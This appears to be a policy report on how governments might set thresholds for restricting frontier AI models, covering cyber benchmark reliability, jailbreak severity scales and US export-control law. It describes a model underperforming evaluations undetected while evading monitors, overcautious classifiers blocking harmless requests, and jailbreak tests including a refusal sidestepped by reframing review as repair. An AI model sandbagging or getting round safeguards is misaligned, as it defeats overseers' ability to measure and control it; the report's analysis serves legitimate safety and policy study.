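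Running the same 40 tasks more times reduces the effect of luck on each one, but it doesn't make the sample of tasks larger. Related tasks also add less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. SRE-Bench has 262 tasks, for example, but OpenAI reports that they derive from only 19 programs.

Range results are even less precise. The same calculation gives an interval of 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Luck could explain part of the apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview, although the later version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real gain.

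Elicitation often affects a model's score more than statistical error does. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved around 8% of its cyber puzzles only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. On a 40-task test, 8% is about three tasks. A model that passed as safe after solving 19 tasks (47.5%) on a small token budget could solve 22 (55%) on a larger one and exceed the threshold with the same weights.

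The token budget affects scores most on long tasks, since these use up a small budget first. UK AISI estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. No model it tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

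A serious attacker could afford these budgets. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt at a cyber range using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much weaker open model. A test that stops at 2.5 million tokens is therefore a poor guide to what a serious attacker could do with the same model.

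Scores also depend on the model's tools and the scoring rules. UK AISI notes that its simple agent software lowers success rates in its puzzle tests. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four, so it would exceed a 60% cut-off only if allowed more than one attempt. OpenAI found that SEC-Bench Pro's public grader could not always identify which flaw a model had triggered, which limited how high scores could go. It replaced the grader with an AI agent that checks the model's work.

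A model could even score low deliberately. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to underperform on evaluations without being detected. Astra was following instructions in that case, and OpenAI did not report that it held back in its cyber tests. Still, the possibility is another reason to give more weight to a successful attack than to a failed one.

### From a score to a danger

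Even a perfectly measured score cannot fully show what would happen after a model's release. One reason is saturation, the point at which models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. By spring 2026, UK AISI's puzzle suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. UK AISI kept the limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but a safety threshold should reflect what the model can do without it.

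Saturation can also hide a large difference between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look close to the April version of Mythos Preview partly because both scored near the top of the available benchmarks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap in their ability to write exploits. Within months, ExploitBench was saturated too. In early results from Anthropic, only Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards got any further than triggering the flaws. By September, Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

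That perfect score probably overstates Astra's skill, because its training data may have included the older flaws, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built the second version, which uses only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra scored 39% on it. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution, while the original test gives partial credit. On the newer test, Astra still did far better than Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

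A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has passed a minimum level of capability, but using that level as a threshold has the same drawback as using a fixed baseline. The regulator has to either keep restricting models that no longer stand out, or raise the cut-off and explain why a level of capability it used to consider too dangerous is now acceptable.

Test networks are also easier targets than many real ones. The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, it does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a route to the end existed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it initial access. Small token budgets make models look weaker than they are, undefended networks make them look more dangerous, and there is no reason to expect the two errors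 to cancel out.

How much the missing defenders matter depends on the victim. When UK AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. An organisation that relied on a similar system might be little better protected than the range. However, although Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, it did about equally well in Irregular's tests of evasion, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%. That weakness could cause an attack on a well-monitored network to fail.

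These skills are also valuable to defenders. In the same UK AISI exercise, every model used found weaknesses worth fixing. OpenAI also had Astra write reports and repairs for the flaws it found, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. A flaw-finding score is the same whoever uses the model, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more. That depends on who gets access first and how quickly organisations install repairs.

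Restricting a model's release may only delay access to dangerous cyber abilities. UK AISI estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based this estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and warned that open models might not match the more recent gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap holds, keeping a closed model off the market would give defenders a few months to prepare before similar abilities became available without safeguards.

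### Counting attackers and harm

To estimate danger from a benchmark score, an analyst also needs to know how often people would attempt an attack, what share of attempts would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Suppose a model doubles the success rate of a certain attack from 10% to 20%, and each success costs the victim $1 million. If criminals attempt the attack 50 times a year, the model adds five successes and $5 million in losses. If they attempt it 5,000 times, it adds 500 successes and $500 million in losses. The benchmark score could be the same in both cases. The model might also make the attack cheaper, which would attract new attackers and increase the number of attempts.

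*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper, proposes combining such factors in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked probabilities, in which the likelihood of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Its worked example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Analysts break the attack into measurable factors, estimate how AI changes each one, and update the result as new evidence arrives. A benchmark score would be one piece of evidence among several.

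The network's main advantage is that it lets people see where they disagree. Two officials might accept the same test result but assume very different numbers of attackers, and the network would show how much of their disagreement came from that assumption. But some of the most important numbers would still be expert guesses, because criminals don't report their failed attempts and many victims don't disclose successful attacks.

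For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers studied more than 12,000 real cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents and derived seven typical attack chains, each running from early research on a target to the attacker's final goal. They then looked for the stages where AI could do the most to make an attack cheaper or easier, and chose tests for those stages.

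This helps show which scores deserve attention. If criminals can already gather information about a target easily, a model that does it slightly better changes little. If they struggle to write reliable exploits, a large gain on ExploitGym matters more. The Frontier Model Forum recommends similar bottleneck assessments and advises companies to combine several tests, because no single result is likely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Past incidents are a less reliable guide to bottlenecks if a new model makes a different kind of attack practical.

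### Would a fixed benchmark catch a new kind of capability?

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced such a surprise. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

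Many cyber benchmarks include cryptography puzzles whose answers the test's author already knows. The answer is usually a planted mistake in how a program uses an otherwise sound cryptographic method. A perfect score on a fixed set of these puzzles can't show whether a model could also find a weakness in the method itself, however well the testers run the test.

Testers could instead give a model the real standards and ask it to find an attack better than any known one. Some successes would be easy to check, such as a forged signature, but experts would have to review a theoretical weakness to confirm it was real. Failure would be weak evidence that the attack was out of reach, because the same model with a larger budget, or a slightly newer model, might succeed the following month. FrontierCyber and OpenAI's expert-led tests already use this open-ended approach for software flaws, and they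 found problems that no answer key contained.

A weakness in a cryptographic method can affect every product that uses it, and replacing the method may take years, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw in one product with an update. A threshold based only on software exploits and simulated networks could therefore miss a capability with wider effects than the ones it measures.

### Should the government keep its benchmark secret?

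Contamination is another reason to keep test questions private. Astra could recall an old browser flaw, which shows that a model can do well on a public test from memory, even if its developer has not tuned it to the questions. SRE-Bench uses privately written programs for this reason.

Publishing some tests would also help attackers directly. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges based on real software, 21 of which used flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Releasing it before they had fixed those flaws would have given attackers ways to exploit their products. This reason for secrecy weakens once users have installed the fixes, so a government could publish old questions then.

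Secrecy can make a benchmark less accurate. OpenAI found the fault in SEC-Bench Pro's grader because the grader was public, and reported it to the maintainer. Far fewer people can look for errors in a classified benchmark, and a mistake there could lead officials to treat the wrong models as dangerous. Outsiders also can't tell whether the testers used enough tokens, allowed several attempts or counted partial progress, and any of these choices can move a model across a cut-off.

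The government could publish its method without the questions. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives the number of exploit tasks and range attempts, the token limit, the uncertainty in the scores and the main differences between the range and a real network, but it doesn't reveal how to complete the attack. Publishing the same details about the NSA's benchmark would let a developer whose model scored just above the threshold dispute the margin of error without seeing any classified questions. Describing the skills being tested would give developers some idea of what to train for, or what to conceal, but open-ended tasks and regular changes to the questions would limit that problem.

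## How serious must a jailbreak be to justify withdrawing a model?

Cyber benchmark scores don't account for a model's safeguards, which were the subject of the June dispute over Fable 5. Judging that dispute requires a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

### Why "no jailbreaks" cannot be the threshold

The simplest rule, withdrawing any model that someone has jailbroken, would probably take every frontier model off the market. Anthropic said in June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that it doubted any developer could yet achieve perfect resistance. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because its own product had just been jailbroken, but outside evidence also supports this view.

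*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why safeguards cannot stop every jailbreak. Safeguards learn from examples to draw an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no trained system sorts every new request correctly, so a determined attacker can keep looking for a harmful request that gets through.

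*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a paper by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Each model resisted most of the attacks, but not all.

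A zero-jailbreak rule would also ignore large improvements. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, tested jailbreaks it already knew about and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The rule would treat all three models alike. A count of working jailbreaks is not much better as a threshold, because it gives a trivial jailbreak the same weight as a disastrous one.

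### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic's main defence in June was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports how it tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. A task-specific jailbreak lets the model complete only one task. Universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic more because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each task.

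Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic and outside testers tried to make it carry out realistic attacks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Many testers instead attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
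|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; sometimes several steps of an attack; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 version | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 version | Five days adapting one method, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
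| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 version | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

The drop from 57% to 5% is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessor's, though SC Media quotes Anthropic's caveat that the tasks were mostly simple. The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their totals suggest. Participants could not use the programming interface to automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Even if the 2,000 private submissions were independent attempts of equal quality, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.15%,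 and a serious attacker could make thousands of attempts.

Hours of effort are hard to compare too. UK AISI got answers about hacking within a few hours, while the public bounty produced only two small successes in about 1,000 hours. But bounty hunters had to get the model to finish a whole task, which is harder than getting it to answer one question. UK AISI also warned against treating the time it took as a measure of Fable 5's relative strength, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

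In its summary of this work, CNAS wrote that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days, which seems to contradict Anthropic's account. UK AISI's findings, quoted in the system card, are compatible with both accounts. UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on questions about discovering and exploiting flaws. In agentic work the jailbreak sometimes produced several malicious steps, but UK AISI could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. CNAS omitted this limit. Anthropic's June 12 statement named UK AISI among its testers but didn't mention the jailbreak.

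The two organisations also define "universal" differently. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, and UK AISI's jailbreak may well qualify. It doesn't meet Anthropic's definition because it didn't unblock most cyber tasks from start to finish. UK AISI was still modifying the attack at launch and thought it might yet succeed on long tasks. Anthropic's claim was accurate by its own definition, but it described an unfinished test. On June 30 the company said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

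A rule that only universal jailbreaks justify withdrawal would not explain the government's conduct in 2026. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of testing, and the government did not use export controls against that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that a later universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They add that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Officials may have been more worried about Fable 5 because its underlying model was stronger.

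The range of requests a jailbreak works on is a poor threshold by itself for withdrawing a model. One early ChatGPT jailbreak, known as "Do Anything Now", worked on almost any request, but the model could give a skilled hacker little help. A narrow jailbreak of a much stronger model could do more harm if it got the model to reveal a single unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of machines.

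### What the Amazon researchers found

The jailbreak in the Amazon report was narrow. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and gave a fuller account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Some of the flaws were in open-source code and publicly catalogued, and the researchers had planted others in new code. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then did further manual work to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

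Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass at all, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Her term "test scripts" sounds more innocent than Anthropic's "code demonstrating" an exploit, but both could describe the same file, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack that the fix should stop. An assessor who looked only at the code might be unable to tell whether it was meant to test a fix or demonstrate an exploit.

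Moussouris's view carries some weight because she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of their views on the export controls than of the jailbreak's severity.

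The government's brief public description, quoted by CNAS, was of a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". This supports the source's credibility but doesn't indicate how much harm the jailbreak could do. CNAS also writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. If so, they may have seen evidence that Moussouris had not. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amodei and colleagues told officials the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. Officials have not published a technical reply.

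### The comparison with other models

Anthropic tested that argument by checking whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists could produce the exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

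The comparison with other models is the most important evidence in the dispute, because withdrawing a model protects people only from what attackers can't get elsewhere. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 barely hinders attackers and deprives defenders of everything else it could do for them. If no other model could write it, even a narrow jailbreak would give attackers something new. How clever the jailbreak is or how quickly someone found it matters much less.

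However, the comparison used known and planted flaws, which are easy targets, so it couldn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Officials needed to know whether the same technique would make Fable 5 find or exploit flaws that other models could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but the fact that eight models matched one exploit doesn't establish this for harder targets.

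Testers could measure how much capability a jailbreak unlocks by running it on tasks where the models' scores differ widely. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the model has to build a working exploit from known crashes in Firefox. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If a jailbroken Fable 5 scored 10%, the jailbreak would have unlocked almost nothing that Opus 4.8 doesn't already offer. A score of 30% would mean that it had recovered about a quarter of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and a score of 85% would mean that it had effectively removed the safeguards.

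Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and didn't report how many attempts each model needed. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry. This would deal with both problems.

Trying to reproduce a reported jailbreak would also expose false alarms. SecurityWeek describes a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

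### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic's explanation for the Amazon result depends on where it had set its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Security professionals do this work too, but Fable 5's classifiers should block it because they can't tell who is asking.
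- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and repairing simple or already identified flaws.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign requests as a safety margin, so that a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A minor jailbreak may then reach only material that was unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon finding falls within it.

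That fits the flaw-finding, which other models could match. The exploit demonstration fits less well, since Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk group. Anthropic can fairly answer that every model it tested could write this exploit. But its categories then depend on what other models can do as well as on the type of request, and a classifier has to classify each request before anyone has compared the models.

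Anthropic trained a classifier after the order. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. If the classifier blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real repeated attempts are not independent, and they may alert Anthropic's monitors. The company also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The timing of a block also matters. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

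Anthropic hasn't published how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, but even a small increase can affect many people because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and a stricter classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests instead of 95% but blocks 2% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. It would stop four more malicious requests a day and block about 10,000 more harmless ones.

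Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. The 99% figure counts against her first claim, but the extra false alarms support the second. In July, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power.

Much of what the Amazon researchers needed a workaround to get in June was permitted less than three months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the more capable model it released in September, says that the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Its safeguards also raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. A threshold based on whether a model broke its developer's rules would have counted the same behaviour as a failure in June but not in September.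 It would also penalise developers for setting cautious rules, because getting a model to answer a question only counts as a jailbreak if the rules forbid the answer.

### Two scales of severity

Anthropic proposed a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
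- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets zero.

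The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in common software or the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

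CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, a few days before Anthropic announced its criteria. It also has four axes:

- **Universality** runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains.
- **Depth** runs from a single question, through a longer conversation, to long agentic work.
- **Unlocks** runs from mild or already available abilities to ones that could cause severe harm and were otherwise out of reach.
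- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

CNAS gives no numerical scores and no rule for combining the axes.

The table applies both scales to the Amazon finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak. In the hypothetical case, a team of experts spends three months developing a technique and reports it only to the developer. The technique works on the first attempt for nearly every cyber task, including long attacks, and gives full access to Mythos-level exploit writing. It doesn't work on biology or other subjects.

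| Scale and criterion | Amazon finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Top score |
| CJS: breadth | Not needed; several flaws, one type of task | At or near the top |
| CJS: ease of weaponisation | Not needed; simple request, some manual work | High |
| CJS: discoverability | Not needed; high once the press described it | Zero |
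| CJS: level | CJS-0 | Probably High or Critical |
| CNAS: universality | Low | Middle, because it covers one domain |
| CNAS: depth | Middle | Top |
| CNAS: unlocks | Low | Top |
| CNAS: diffusion | High once the press described it | Low |
| CNAS: overall | No total | No total |

On both scales, the invented jailbreak unlocks far more dangerous capabilities than the Amazon finding does. Under CJS, the Amazon finding is dismissed on capability gain alone, but CNAS's scale keeps all four results, so an official could still cite how widely the method had spread.

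A small change in judgement could also change the CJS result. If an assessor decided that Fable 5 had given attackers even a slight gain, perhaps by finding the flaws faster than Opus 4.8, scoring would continue, and the jailbreak would earn points for working on several flaws, for being simple and for being public. The step from zero to one on the first criterion could therefore affect the outcome more than any later step. Moussouris defended Fable 5 partly by saying that nobody could fix the behaviour without harming the model, but under CJS the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level.

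CNAS's separate axis for depth is useful for cases like UK AISI's jailbreak, which went from answering single questions to performing parts of an attack within about two days. CJS has no such axis, so the same progress would have to count as greater breadth or capability gain. But CJS separates how hard a technique is to learn from how hard it is to use, which CNAS combines under diffusion. This matters for a public jailbreak that only an expert can operate. CJS covers only cyber tasks, so a jailbreak that also unlocked help with biological weapons would get no extra points.

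### What the scales leave undecided

CNAS does not say how much each axis should count, so two officials could agree on every rating in the table and still disagree about which jailbreak was worse. CJS adds its scores, which gives a point for discoverability the same weight as a point for capability gain. A news report that makes a jailbreak easier to find could therefore raise its level without any change in what the model does. Assessors can also use their discretion to raise the level above the one the total gives.

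Neither proposal sets a threshold for withdrawing a model. CNAS lists possible responses, from a patch to cutting off public access, and calls for stronger action when the risk is higher, but it doesn't say which ratings would justify which response. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately, but it doesn't promise to take the model offline.

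A severity threshold also depends on who scores the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with unpublished criteria, and have a commercial reason to play them down. Some reports are never graded. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A severity threshold would not have helped, because nobody appears to have assessed the report.

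Anthropic published the CJS draft in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling on other developers to join the work. By early December, there was no public sign of a final version or of formal adoption by a government or another developer.

Anthropic has started to use the scale's language. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and in September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The newer claim covers harm as well as breadth, but it doesn't indicate whether testers found any jailbreaks at the High level, one step below Critical.

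## Can access by foreign nationals serve as a threshold?

Even a severe jailbreak does damage only when someone misuses it, so a government might restrict who can use a model instead of restricting the model itself. US law already defines who is foreign, so nationality seems a convenient way to divide users. But when the Commerce Department restricted access by nationality in June, everyone, including Americans, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

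According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. An email address and a payment card don't show a customer's citizenship.

A passport check at login would not have solved the problem either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (Mondaq) that many requests arrive through APIs, from other companies' internal tools or from automated agents. A Canadian contractor may write prompts through an American company's account, and the model's provider may know only the account holder.

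### The legal basis of the Commerce letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, but exporters need a licence only in some cases, usually depending on the product, the destination and the user.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without a public comment period. BIS has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, most recently in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern specific customers and often precede a public rule. The June 12 letter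 instead required a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text News Times published.

One of the two legal authorities Commerce cited was BIS's military-intelligence rule, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence use, in China, Russia and certain other countries. The rule names agencies in ten countries, such as Russia's GRU.

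The rule defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work such as building, operating or repairing items on certain military control lists. Breaking into an ordinary company's network would not obviously qualify. But the rule also covers products destined for a military-intelligence agency, so officials could apply it to Fable 5 based on who might use the model, without showing that the use fitted the definition.

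Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the risk some factual support in the public record, but finds no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The best argument for such a wide order is that an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, perhaps through a front company in Germany, but the order would not stop the same officer from using a front company in Ohio.

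The rule also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a sale to the GRU, but the same presumption would have applied to a German hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 to check its software.

The other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for identifying such a technology, which they said required interagency consultation and public notice. They also asked about the "evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision and whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, BIS head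 Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Foreign persons and deemed exports

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The law also exempts certain protected individuals, including refugees, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. An Indian engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not.

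Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Iranian engineer on a work visa, it has legally exported them to Iran. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would normally count as Canadian.

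Even this established rule can be hard to apply. When BIS revised its definitions, several commenters complained that it was hard to tell whether someone was a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS agreed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that the complaint had merit, but said the issue was too complex to resolve in that rule.

The June letter covered "any destination worldwide" as well as foreign persons, so Anthropic would also have needed a licence to serve a US citizen in Beijing, if using the model from there counts as an export. Anthropic's public summary mentioned only foreign nationals.

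### Does answering a prompt "release" technology?

Export law applies to Fable 5's users only if Anthropic exports something when the model answers them. Giving someone a copy of the weights would be the clearest case of an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A rule on weights could affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some the company might need to repair the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers. To restrict ordinary users, Commerce has to argue either that access to the running model is a release or that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology.

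#### Access to the model

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough, because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's text output, so Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model to that user.

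BIS's past treatment of cloud computing supports this view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies still rely on, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS also said in the 2016 rule that, with narrow exceptions, the regulations do not control services as such.

As of April 2026, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers some activities by Americans that support military-intelligence users. Commerce would therefore probably have had a stronger case for forbidding Anthropic to serve the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, than for requiring a licence for every foreign customer.

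Giving object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that, similarly, the possibility of distilling a model from its answers should not turn access into a release. This comparison supports access for the Canadian in Texas more than for the German company, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. But Anthropic doesn't send the German company a copy of the model in any form.

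In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled US technology remotely. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power to regulate such access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

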